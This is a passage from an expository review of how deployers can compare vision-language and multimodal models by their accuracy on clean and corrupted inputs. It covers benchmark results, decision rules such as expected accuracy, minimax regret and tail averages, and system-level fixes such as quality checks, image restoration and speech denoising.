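The study's testbed included 86 models with a method designed to make them robust. Most of these methods gave no effective robustness on the natural shifts, and others gave some but lowered accuracy. One test scored models on their worst answer among nearly identical video frames. On that test, networks with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist an attacker's distortions, averaged 6.7 points above the line. Yet the ResNet-50 networks with a robustness method averaged 8.5 points lower than the same network without one.

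### From classifiers to multimodal models

These results are at least five years old, and most of the models were trained on a single labelled dataset. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with text from the web, didn't fit the pattern. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP lost 6 points on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lost 12.

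Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness. In one experiment, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one network on the pictures with that text and another on the pictures with their usual labels. The network trained with text was about as robust as ordinary models with the same accuracy on standard test images, so language was not the cause. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from more diverse training images.

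*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) argues that part of CLIP's advantage came from the choice of clean test. A model scores lower on a clean test that doesn't match its training data. The line used to predict shifted accuracy from clean accuracy then gives too low a prediction, and the model looks robust because it beats it. When the clean test was made from web photographs with captions, the ImageNet models looked robust instead. Predicting from two clean tests removed much of the discrepancy. For models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both, the average prediction error on one shifted test fell from 2.2 points to just under 1. This supports a more careful version of the rule, in which the buyer looks at several clean benchmarks of different origin.

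Training on web data also makes everyday damage familiar to models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found pictures with ImageNet-C's kinds of damage in LAION, a huge web collection. They see this as a defect of ImageNet-C, which can no longer test how models trained on web data handle unfamiliar damage. But it is good news for a buyer who expects ordinary blur and JPEG artefacts, because the training that raises clean accuracy also exposes the model to that damage.

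Their own benchmark uses six highly artificial distortions, and on these the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers. It also shows that clean scores can't distinguish one good model from another when they are close to the ceiling. One large model got 99.8 percent on the clean version of the task and 24.6 percent when patches of other images covered parts of the picture.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 image models on nine qualities and found that most of the qualities improve together. Transformers trained on a larger dataset had higher clean accuracy (84 percent instead of 81) and kept more of it on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C (75 percent instead of 69). But one training recipe barely changed clean accuracy (80 percent instead of 79) while reducing the share kept under corruption from 50 percent to 6. A fall that steep needs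 replication, but if it holds up, two models with nearly the same clean score can perform very differently on damaged images.

### A larger loss from a higher start

For models that answer questions, the clearest support for the rule is that a capable model can lose more accuracy than another and still be the more accurate of the two. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest clean accuracy, at 84.2 percent, which was 10.5 points above Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Heavy visual noise lowered Gemini's accuracy by 10.6 points and Qwen's by only 3.3, but Gemini still scored 73.6 percent to Qwen's 70.4. A buyer who chose Qwen for its smaller drop would have got more wrong answers both with and without the noise.

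Gemini 3.5 Flash fell behind Qwen under the same noise, but it may still be the better choice if most inputs are clean. It leads by 4.8 points on clean inputs and trails by 7.6 under noise, so it gives more correct answers overall unless more than about 38 percent of the inputs are that noisy. This calculation treats every error as equally serious, which a carmaker, for example, could not accept.

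In other tests, the model strongest on clean inputs also tended to be strongest on damaged ones. On degraded medical images, InternVL3-78B was the best model at every level of damage in *MedQ-Deg* (2026), although it too lost a lot of accuracy at the strongest level. In the driving benchmark by Fu and colleagues, the best of 11 models on clean inputs also had the best average over nine corruptions in 77 percent of random resamplings of the data. Saxena and colleagues found that the model with the highest clean accuracy had the lowest mean corruption error on both of their question sets. That result is partly built into the metric, which includes mistakes the model would also make on clean inputs.

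However, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 visual corruptions in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated. How much this weakens the rule depends on what robustness means. If it means a small drop in accuracy, a weak correlation is compatible with the rule, because when drops are unrelated to clean accuracy, the model that starts higher will on average end higher. The rule is unreliable if models that start higher tend to drop so much further that they lose their lead, or if drops vary so much from model to model that they outweigh differences in clean accuracy.

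### Failures that every model shares

Another argument is that switching models does little about the worst failures. The clearest case is strong upsampling in the MMBench results of Saxena and colleagues. Subtracting each model's drop from its clean accuracy leaves all nine models in their main comparison between 53 and 62 percent. Qwen3-VL-30B, the most accurate model on clean inputs, scores 61.3, and the best model under strong upsampling scores 62.1, a difference of about seven questions in 869. A buyer who chose on clean accuracy would therefore lose almost no accuracy in that condition, but none of the nine would give an acceptable result. The buyer would do better to fix the software that enlarges the images.

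*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) offers some support, based on much smaller changes such as moving the picture by a few pixels or rewording the question. The stability patterns of small open models predicted, with high precision, whether much larger closed models would answer correctly. Some questions therefore seem to be fragile for nearly all models. But this doesn't show that models fail under the same kinds of damage, and the argument is much weaker for damage such as grain, where the choice of model does matter.

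### A score that already exists

Clean scores are also available for more models. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025) analysed the 50 highest-scoring and the 50 lowest-scoring multimodal models on MMBench. Robustness profiles take many more runs to produce, and even VLM-RobustBench covers only 15 models.

A profile can also go out of date when the developer releases a new version, as happened with the two Gemini Flash models. Developers usually publish results on clean inputs with the model, so a buyer who relies on them can decide on the day of release.

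### What the rule depends on

The rule holds only if a model's lead on clean inputs is large compared with the scatter around the line. Taori and colleagues' classifiers ranged from AlexNet to far stronger networks, and almost any sensible test would show a strong correlation over so wide a range. Buyers usually choose among the leading models, which are much closer together. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B led Qwen3-VL-8B by half a point, or about four questions. Even when based on two clean tests, Shi and colleagues' predictions were off by about a point on average, which is enough to reverse a lead that small.

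The clean benchmark also has to measure the ability that the product needs. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four commercial models could tell which way the symbols on an eye chart point. Their scores differed by up to 54 percentage points. GPT scored highest in fast mode, at 97.0 percent, and Grok scored highest when the models reasoned at length, at 96.6 percent. Which model was best therefore depended on the mode, even with undamaged images.

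*Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* suggests a way to check the rule for a given use. It defines a benchmark's redundancy as the average correlation between its ranking of models and those of the other benchmarks in the same field. If a test on damaged inputs ranked the leading models almost exactly as the clean tests do, a buyer could skip it.

Finally, the damage must not affect features that some models rely on and others ignore. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can make the correlation negative, so that the models with the best clean scores do worst on shifted data. Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between the two scores for models that detect tumours in tissue slides, which hospitals stain and photograph differently. Models that were about 95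 percent accurate on slides from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from 50 percent (chance) to 95 percent on slides from a new hospital.

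## The view that the conditions of use should decide

A hospital choosing among those tumour detectors would learn far more from testing them on its own slides than from their scores on familiar ones. Supporters of choosing by the conditions of use want every deployer to run such a test, or at least to reweight published results to match the inputs the system will receive. On this view, no model is the most robust in all conditions. A warehouse with dim cameras and a call centre with bad phone lines could rightly choose different models from the same results.

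Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, argue for this approach because general benchmarks overlook conditions specific to one use, such as how a factory or clinic takes its pictures. A deployer who knows how often each corruption occurs in its own use can also weight them accordingly, whereas benchmarks such as ImageNet-C weight them equally.

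### From logged inputs to a choice

The procedure starts with a list of conditions, which includes undamaged input and each kind of damage the deployer expects. The list has to specify the severity of the damage, because the best model under light grain may not be the best under heavy grain.

Next, the deployer estimates how often each condition occurs. If some version of the system is already running, the simplest way is to draw a few hundred logged inputs at random and have people sort them by condition. The sample should cover whatever makes the inputs vary, such as the seasons for an outdoor camera. Logs can understate how often inputs are damaged, because users who give up after a few bad answers stop sending photographs.

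The deployer can then drop any model that another available model beats in every condition. This doesn't require estimating how often each condition occurs, because the other model would be the better choice under any mix of conditions.

For the models that remain, the deployer computes an average weighted by the mix. If $q_c$ is the share of inputs in condition $c$, the expected accuracy of model $m$ is

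$$\sum_c q_c\,\mathrm{Acc}_{m,c}$$

Errors may be more costly in some conditions than in others, and models differ in price. With $k_c$ for the cost of an error in condition $c$ and $t_m$ for the price of one answer, the quantity to minimise is the expected cost:

$$t_m + \sum_c q_c\,k_c\,(1-\mathrm{Acc}_{m,c})$$

The last step is to vary the estimates within plausible limits and see whether the same model still comes out ahead.

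### Gemini or Qwen

In SCEval, the benchmark of pictures, sound and text by Kang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest accuracy of all 14 models on clean inputs and under each of the 14 kinds of damage at the highest severity. A deployer has reason to consider another model only if cost, speed or access rules out Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The cost formula helps show when a model is too expensive. If a wrong answer costs a dollar, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 5.8-point lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash on clean inputs is worth 5.8 cents per question. Under heavy visual noise, its lead is worth 10.8 cents.

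Suppose that the choice is between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. (Gemini 3 Pro must be out of reach too, because it also beats both in every condition.) Flash is more accurate on clean inputs and under 13 of the 14 kinds of damage. Qwen is more accurate only under noise, by 70.37 percent to 62.75. If a share $p$ of the inputs is very noisy and the rest are clean, the two models are equally accurate when

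$$78.39(1-p) + 62.75p = 73.63(1-p) + 70.37p$$

$$p = \frac{4.76}{4.76 + 7.62} \approx 0.38$$

That is the threshold mentioned earlier, above which Qwen is the better choice. Real mixes contain more than two conditions, as in this invented one:

| Condition | Share of inputs | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50% | 78.39 | 73.63 |
| Heavy visual noise | 30% | 62.75 | 70.37 |
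| Muted sound | 10% | 71.00 | 69.72 |
| Typing errors | 10% | 72.53 | 69.60 |
| Expected accuracy | | 72.4 | 71.9 |

Flash is half a point ahead. But if the noisy share were 35 percent instead of 30, with correspondingly fewer clean inputs, Qwen would be ahead. An estimate based on 400 hand-sorted inputs could be off by that much. The two models are effectively tied for this deployer, who can choose the cheaper or faster one.

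The break-even point also depends on what the other inputs are like. Flash leads Qwen by 7.65 points on overexposed pictures but by only 1.28 with muted sound. If every input without noise were overexposed, Qwen would draw level if half of all inputs had noise. If every input without noise had muted sound instead, 14 percent would be enough, although that figure is less reliable because the annotators rejected so many muted clips.

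"Noisy" has to mean the same thing in the log as in the benchmark. Kang and colleagues give scores at each severity for Qwen and for Gemini 3 Flash, an earlier model than 3.5 Flash:

| Severity of noise | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.95 | 73.63 |
| 10 | 78.72 | 73.62 |
| 30 | 74.53 | 72.32 |
| 50 | 71.84 | 71.91 |
| 70 | 67.79 | 70.37 |

Gemini leads up to severity 30, the two models are level at 50, and Qwen leads only at 70. A deployer whose pictures are mostly a little grainy would choose the wrong model if they relied on the results for heavy noise.

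The cost of errors can move the break-even point further than any of this. Noisy pictures might come mainly from security cameras at night, when a mistake is most serious. If an error on a noisy input costs $r$ times as much as one on a clean input, the break-even share between 3.5 Flash and Qwen becomes

$$p = \frac{4.76}{4.76 + 7.62\,r}$$

It falls to 24 percent when such errors cost twice as much, and to 6 percent when they cost ten times as much.

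The benchmark scores themselves are open to doubt. Kang and colleagues also report clean accuracy for each of the three collections from which they drew their questions. Qwen's average across the collections, weighted by number of questions, is 71.9 percent instead of 73.6, which would raise the original break-even share from 38 to 46 percent. The test of being "beaten in every condition" also needs a margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Qwen on clean inputs and under 13 kinds of damage, but trails it by 0.11 points under noise, which is less than one question in 273. A strict reading would keep Qwen on the list because of that difference alone.

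### Rules for the worst condition

Average accuracy can hide errors that are concentrated in one group of users. Blind and low-vision people's photographs are often blurred or badly framed, so a model that fails on blur may serve them badly even if its expected accuracy over all users is acceptable. A deployer may also not know how often each kind of damage will occur, for instance before a product's first release. Some decision rules for these cases compare models by their performance in the worst conditions instead of on average.

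A floor sets a minimum accuracy for every condition. Another rule chooses the model whose lowest accuracy is highest, and a variant of it chooses the smallest worst-case drop. Minimax regret compares each model with the best available model in the same condition. A model's regret in condition $c$ is

$$\max_{m'} \mathrm{Acc}_{m',c} - \mathrm{Acc}_{m,c}$$

and the rule chooses the model whose largest regret is smallest. This is how the rules compare the same two models over clean inputs and all 14 kinds of heavy damage:

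| Rule | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 64 percent | Fails under noise | Passes | Qwen |
| Highest worst accuracy | 62.75 (noise) | 64.10 (dropped words) | Qwen |
| Smallest worst-case drop | 15.64 (noise) | 9.53 (dropped words) | Qwen |
| Smallest largest regret | 7.62 (noise) | 7.65 (overexposure) | Flash, barely |

A floor is defensible when something outside the comparison sets it, such as a contract or the accuracy of the clerks the system will assist. Otherwise, choosing the floor amounts to choosing the model. Here, both models pass a floor of 62, and neither passes a floor of 65. A floor also doesn't rank the models that pass it, so the deployer still needs expected accuracy or cost to choose among them.

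Choosing the model with the highest worst-case accuracy makes sense when the mix of conditions could shift almost entirely to the bad one and errors there are hard to undo, as with a robot that may spend a whole night in fog. The main objection is that one rare condition can decide the choice. In the table, noise alone puts Qwen ahead, and would even if only one input in ten thousand were noisy. Supporters can reasonably answer that a condition so rare doesn't belong on the list, but excluding it still requires judging how frequent it is, and each condition then counts either fully or not at all.

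Choosing the model with the smallest worst-case drop is harder to defend. It can help a deployer who has used the clean score to plan, for example, how many people will check the answers, and who mainly fears an unexpected fall in accuracy. But the people who receive the answers are affected by the accuracy itself, not by the size of the drop.

#### Regret and its problems

A condition that is hard for every model can also distort a worst-case rule. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show this with a small example. The task is to choose one guess, 0.3 or 0.6, without knowing which of two sources the numbers will come from. The first source always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. These are the expected squared errors:

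| Guess | First source | Second source | Worst error | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The second source is so random that no guess does well on it. Under a worst-case rule, that source alone still determines the choice of 0.6, which lowers the error there by 0.03 but raises it by 0.21 on the first source. Regret excludes the error that even the better guess would make, so minimax regret leads to 0.3.

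Similarly, strong upsampling causes every model's largest drop in the MMBench results of Saxena and colleagues, so ranking the models by worst-case drop compares them on that corruption alone.

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which the regret rule does badly. Restated as accuracies, with 49 for a score just below 50, it looks like this:

| Model | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Largest regret |
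|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Y | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Z | 49 | 60 | 51 |

Minimax regret selects Y, although Z is only one point worse than Y in the first condition and 50 points better in the second. A worst-case rule selects Z, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice.

Nobody would choose X, but including it changes the choice between Y and Z because it makes both look poor in the first condition. Without X, the largest regret would be 50 for Y and 1 for Z, and the rule would select Z. A deployer who uses regret should therefore first remove every model that it couldn't or wouldn't deploy. In the SCEval example, measuring regret against Gemini 3.1 Pro as well would turn the near tie into a clear lead for Flash, whose largest regret would be 10.8 points, compared with 13.4 for Qwen.

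Theoretical work on training gives regret some support. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) studies how to fit a linear model when the data it is used on may differ from the observed data by a limited amount. As that amount shrinks towards zero, worst-case optimisation and many simpler methods do about as well as any method can. With larger changes, worst-case optimisation can fall short by a factor that depends on the number of variables, whereas minimising the largest regret attains the best possible rate. These comparisons use regret as the measure, though, and someone who cares about the worst outcome itself need not accept it. Fitting a regression also differs from choosing between finished models.

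*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) likewise describes worst-case optimisation as potentially too conservative, but it identifies a broad range of mild cases in which optimising the ordinary average is good enough and minimising regret adds nothing. It also mentions the criticism that regret rules may allow more optimistic choices as the range of possible conditions widens, whereas most people would expect more uncertainty to call for more caution.

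#### Averaging over the worst few percent

A compromise is to average over the worst part of the mix, for instance the worst 5 or 20 percent. Statisticians call this conditional value at risk, which *DORO* (2021) describes as the expected loss on the worst share $\alpha$ of the data. It equals the ordinary average when $\alpha$ is 100 percent and approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ shrinks.

The deployer has to calculate the average over the worst share of inputs from the model's accuracy under each condition, not from single right or wrong answers. The deployer ranks the conditions from the model's lowest accuracy to its highest, then averages the accuracies from the lowest up until the conditions make up the chosen share of inputs. With single answers, the worst 20 percent would be all errors for any model that gets at least a quarter of its questions wrong, so the measure could not distinguish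 between such models.

In the invented mix above, the worst 20 percent of inputs for Gemini 3.5 Flash are all noisy, so its tail average is 62.8. Qwen's worst 20 percent are inputs with typing errors or muted sound, and its tail average is 69.7, so Qwen is well ahead. If only 1 percent of inputs were noisy and 79 percent were clean, Flash's tail average would rise to 71.3 and Qwen's would stay at 69.7, so Flash would be ahead. A rule based on the worst accuracy would favour Qwen in both cases.

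Tail averages suit a deployer who has a rough idea of the mix and wants to give bad conditions more weight than a plain average gives them. But an exact value for the share $\alpha$ is hard to justify, and the result can depend on it. In the original mix, Qwen leads for any share below about 89 percent and Flash leads above that. *DORO* shows a further advantage in training, where keeping the tail loss low also keeps the loss low for the worst-off group of at least a given size, without anyone having to identify the groups.

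### Measures that disagree

Published robustness measures have the same choices built into them, and they name different winners from the same test. These are the best of the nine models in the main comparison by Saxena and colleagues:

| Measure | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Qwen3-VL-30B (90.7) | InternVL3.5-14B (42.0) |
| Mean corruption error | Qwen3-VL-30B (62.9%) | InternVL3.5-14B (85.0%) |
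| Mean relative corruption error | Qwen3-VL-30B (3.5%) | Qwen3-VL-4B (−6.8%) |
| Worst-case drop | Qwen3-VL-4B (26.3) | Molmo2-4B and Molmo2-8B (5.6) |
| Share of harmless mild damage | Molmo2-8B (90.5%) | Qwen3-VL-4B (95.2%) |

The last measure is the share of the 42 corruptions that lower a model's score by no more than one point at the mildest severity.

On MMBench, the rankings differ less than they seem to. Molmo2-8B ranks first on mild damage, with 38 of 42 corruptions harmless, but three other models, including Qwen3-VL-30B, have 37. Qwen3-VL-30B has the lowest corruption error in all ten categories of damage, from blur to colour changes. Its worst-case drop is 3.1 points larger than that of the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, but 2.3 of those points come from the 30B model's higher clean score.

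Upsampling alone decides which model has the smallest worst-case drop. A deployer who never enlarges images can exclude it. Elastic distortion then causes the largest drop for every model, and Qwen3-VL-30B does best, losing 23.2 points compared with 25.8 for Qwen3-VL-4B. Considering only the conditions that occur in use removes most of the disagreement, as supporters of this view would expect.

MMMU-Pro gives a clearer example of a weak model with a small drop. Molmo2-8B loses at most 5.6 points, but it scores only 31.2 percent on clean images. InternVL3.5-14B loses up to 9.6 points, and its worst score, 32.4 percent, is still higher than Molmo2-8B's clean score. Molmo2-8B scores only 7.4 points higher with the image than without it, so damaging the image can lower its score only a little.

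The negative figure for Qwen3-VL-4B is an even weaker reason to choose it. The model scored higher on damaged images than on clean ones in 74 percent of the settings. But it barely uses the images on MMMU-Pro, and its single clean result may have been low by chance, which would make almost any damage appear to help.

The same thing happens with charts and tables in the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues. They measure retention, which is accuracy on damaged inputs as a share of accuracy on clean ones, and average it over 15 damaged settings. Of the 18 systems they tested, the one with the highest average retention extracts the text from the image and passes it to GPT-5.1. It keeps 98.2 percent of its clean accuracy on average, but its clean accuracy is 26.4 percent, the lowest of the 18. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking keeps only 62.4 percent of its clean accuracy in its worst setting, but it still answers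 almost twice as many questions correctly there as the text-extraction system does on clean images.

Cheng and colleagues try to avoid this problem with a composite index. They take the cube root of three numbers multiplied together: clean accuracy, average retention and worst-case retention. The index does put the text-extraction system last on charts and tables, and Gemini 3 Flash first. But multiplying clean accuracy by worst-case retention simply gives the accuracy in the worst setting, so the index reduces to

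$$\sqrt[3]{\text{worst accuracy} \times \text{average retention}}$$

If a developer improves a model's accuracy on clean images and leaves its accuracy on damaged ones unchanged, average retention falls and lowers the index, even though the model is better. Expected accuracy can't fall in this way. A deployer who knows the mix of clean and damaged images has little use for such an index, and one who doesn't would learn more from the separate accuracies.

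### Letting a language model choose the damage

Few deployers have a list of conditions ready, and many have no labelled images of their own. Koddenbrock and colleagues built the open-source tool DeepBench for these deployers. The user describes the setting in a few sentences, and a language model (GPT-4o by default) selects suitable corruptions from a fixed list of about 16, such as shadow, rain and motion blur. DeepBench then applies these to the user's images at several strengths and runs the candidate models on the results.

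Without correct answers, the tool can't measure accuracy, so it counts how often a model changes its answer when the image is damaged. For an image $x$ and $K$ damaged versions of it, the flip rate of model $f$ is

$$\mathrm{FP}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{f(c(x,\theta_k)) \neq f(x)\}$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the settings of the $k$-th corruption. This gives the deployer one firm guarantee. A correct answer can't become wrong without changing, so a model's drop in accuracy can never exceed its flip rate on the same images.

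Koddenbrock and colleagues tried the tool in six settings: driving, medicine, manufacturing, satellite images, faces and hand-held photographs of food. They asked GPT-4o ten times which corruptions suited each setting and kept those that appeared in most of its answers. To check the selections, they wrote a short list of obvious matches and mismatches, for example that rain suits driving but not X-rays, and GPT-4o never contradicted it.

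*Domain-Specific Robustness Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, a later and larger study by Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, compared eleven language models on this task. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout also made no such mistakes, while Mistral-8x7B made the most. Larger models were not consistently better at it.

The results support the claim that the setting matters. Among the five image models in the later study, CLIP was the most robust on average and LLaVA changed its answers least, but no model was best in every setting. Training a model further on medical or satellite images could raise its clean accuracy and still make it less robust. In the 2025 study, which covered three models, each measure favoured a different one for driving:

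| Driving images | ALIGN | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Mean corruption error, relative to CLIP | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Flip rate, relative to CLIP | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The table also gives a reason for caution about flips, since CLIP changed its answers most often yet had the lowest corruption error. The later study reports a correlation of about −0.90 between flip rate and accuracy over all combinations of model, setting and corruption, and Koddenbrock and colleagues conclude that flips are a reliable substitute for accuracy. But stronger damage raises flips and lowers accuracy for almost any model, which is enough to produce a strong correlation. A model with fewer flips isn't necessarily more accurate, because repeating the same wrong answer counts as success, as it does in self-consistency scores. Flip rates also don't capture the loss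 of confidence that Sui and colleagues measured in answers that stay correct.

The tasks are simpler than the names of the settings suggest. "Driving" means deciding whether a cropped picture shows a car, a person, a tram or a truck, and "medicine" means telling eight kinds of scan apart, such as a chest X-ray from a mammogram. A buyer of diagnostic software can't conclude much from results on these tasks, though the tool accepts other datasets.

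A more basic problem is that the 2025 prompt asks the language model for "augmentation recommendations", meaning ways of altering images that would be useful in training. GPT-4o recommended mirroring faces because expressions are roughly symmetrical and mirroring makes a dataset more diverse. Neither reason shows whether a camera will ever deliver a mirrored face. Asking which kinds of damage the cameras are likely to produce would be an easy improvement, but the answer would still lack the frequency of each condition, which the deployer would have to get from its own logs.

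## The view that the system around the model should supply the robustness

A deployer can also use a log of damaged inputs to find what it could fix. If a third of its customers' photographs are blurred, it can look for a model that handles blur well or ask those customers for another photograph. Supporters of the second approach think a deployer can remove more errors by engineering than by choosing among models. They can point to strong upsampling, a problem that software causes and no choice of model solves.

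The invented models A and B show how much such a change can matter. A scores 90 on clean images and 60 on blurred ones, and B scores 86 and 78. If 30 percent of the photographs are blurred, A gets 81.0 percent right and B 83.6, so B is the better choice. If the deployer adds a check that detects four in five of the blurred photographs, and every customer asked for a replacement sends a sharp one, only 6 percent of the photographs are still blurred. A then gets 88.2 percent right and B 85.5, so A is the better choice. A deployer that started with A would have gained 2.6 points by switching to B, but gains 7.2 by keeping A and adding the check.

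### Asking for another photograph or recording

A quality check measures a simple property, such as sharpness, brightness or loudness, and rejects inputs below a threshold. It needs little computing and can run on the customer's phone. Asking the customer for a new input can also supply information missing from the first, which is sometimes necessary. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers*, presented at the WACV computer vision conference in 2026, describes a benchmark that damages both the image and the question. Human annotators answered only about 80 percent of its questions correctly.

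The example's weak point is its assumption that every retaken photograph is sharp. If only half were, 18 percent of the inputs would stay blurred and A and B would tie at 84.6 percent. The customers who fail twice will disproportionately include people with old phones or unsteady hands, and blind and low-vision people. A check that keeps rejecting their pictures could exclude some that still contain the answer, like the product photographs in the study by Garg and colleagues. Requesting one retake and then accepting whatever arrives avoids this but leads to some wrong answers.

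The threshold is hard to set by eye. In VLM-RobustBench, mild glass blur did far more harm than strong JPEG compression. A check based on how bad a picture looks to people would therefore reject many harmless inputs and let harmful ones through. The deployer needs the chosen model's robustness profile to set the threshold well.

The model can also do the checking. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, asked models to sort heart traces (ECGs) into normal and abnormal, and to reply "unknown" to anything that was not an ECG or that they could not classify. The test had 1,000 real ECGs and 500 pictures of random lines. The precision and recall figures in the 2025 version, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, imply roughly these counts:

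| Model | Random lines rejected (of 500) | Real ECGs rejected (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | 497 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 486 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 500 | 756 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 889 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 154 | 67 |

Rejecting some of the ECGs may have been sensible if the model could not read them. But a clinic that used GPT-4o-mini to screen recordings would reject almost nine in ten valid ones. These models are old, and the useful finding is that they differ widely on the same instruction. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen did much worse than the 7-billion-parameter one.

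### Restoring the input

When nobody can retake a damaged image, for instance because the footage is old or the camera is on a moving car, software can try to undo the damage before the model processes the input. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* reports that this approach improved accuracy by up to 5.5 percent overall and up to 9 percent on some tasks. Its system uses image denoisers for 18 kinds of damage and a prompted language model that rewrites garbled questions. Training the denoisers took about 72 hours in total.

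The image denoisers helped less than rewriting the question. Three of the five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best when the system cleaned only the question, and the other two did best when it cleaned both the question and the image. The denoisers could barely repair elastic distortion. The best one reached a structural similarity of 0.51 on it, where 1 is a perfect match with the original, and at least 0.75 on every other corruption. With the denoiser switched on, Gemini lost more accuracy on elastically distorted images than any other model did. Elastic distortion was also among the most harmful corruptions in VLM-RobustBench, so restoration failed on a kind of damage that deployers would especially want to repair.

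Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust-U1*, have the multimodal model restore the picture itself. They start from BAGEL, an open model that can generate images as well as interpret them, and train it in three stages:

1. The model learns to turn damaged images into clean ones.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards restorations that match the original in pixel structure and in content.
3. The model learns to answer questions with both the damaged and the restored picture in view.

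On R-Bench, a test of real-world damage, the overall score rose from 0.577 to 0.740. Most of that rise comes from image captions, where the average score went up by 0.35, compared with 0.08 for open questions and 0.06 for multiple choice. Captions of lightly damaged pictures improved as much as captions of badly damaged ones, so the training may partly have taught the model to write captions that score well on the benchmark. Leaving out the restored picture in the third stage lowered the multiple-choice score by only about 0.02, although including it means generating a whole image before every answer.

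#### Invented detail

Restoration software usually has no information about what damaged the picture. In that case, many different clean frames could have produced the damaged one, as *Grounding Degradations in Natural Language for All-In-One Video Restoration* (Janjua, Ghasemabadi and colleagues, 2026) points out. The software has to output one of them, so a blurred 8 on a form may come back as a crisp 3.

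Tang and colleagues give an example from BAGEL before they trained it. Asked which way the car ahead was travelling, BAGEL restored the picture wrongly, described the result as having no vehicle in the middle of the road, and answered "straight" when the car was going left. Robust-U1 answered correctly, and its access to the damaged original offers some protection against such mistakes. A person who checks the answer against the restored picture alone has no such protection, because a guessed detail looks as sharp as a real one.

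Real inputs can have several kinds of damage at once. According to *Seeing Through the PRISM* (2026), a paper on scientific images, methods that remove one kind at a time can cause cascading artefacts, overcorrect, or lose meaningful signal.

#### Denoised speech

The results for sound are worse. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, took 500 recordings of mock medical consultations, added hospital noise, beeps and static at various strengths, and ran four speech recognisers with and without a widely used denoiser. Denoising increased the word error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 points. It did so even on the original recordings, by 1.3 to 3.2 points. These are the error rates, in percent, under the loudest background noise:

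| Recogniser | Noisy recording | After denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.3 | 12.3 |
| Whisper Large-v3 | 8.8 | 25.8 |
| Parakeet | 10.9 | 16.8 |

Chondhekar and colleagues suggest that modern recognisers already cope with noise because they were trained on noisy recordings, and that the denoiser, which is designed to make audio pleasant for human listeners, removes cues they use. The study tested only one denoiser, with artificially added noise, so a denoiser designed for recognition might still help.

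#### Restoration and adaptation

A model may also do badly on restored inputs because it has never met any in training. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, examined this for images. They restored the encoder's output instead of the picture itself: a network learned to turn the vectors for a damaged image back into those for the clean one. A second network, the readout, converts these vectors into a form that the language model can use. Zhu and colleagues compared unrestored and restored vectors, each with the readout either left as it was or retrained, on four models and nine benchmarks. Two of the 36 combinations:

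| | Unrestored, old readout | Restored, old readout | Unrestored, retrained | Restored, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 on GQA | 58.99 | 58.82 | 59.74 | 59.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL on TallyQA | 53.97 | 48.62 | 55.38 | 55.82 |

Restoration with the old readout lowered the score in 30 of the 36 combinations. Retraining the readout on restored vectors gave a better score than that in 33. But restoring and retraining beat retraining alone in only 10, so a deployer that can retrain the readout could usually have skipped the restoration. A deployer that rents a commercial model normally can't retrain its readout, which leaves only restoration with the old readout, and that usually lowered the score.

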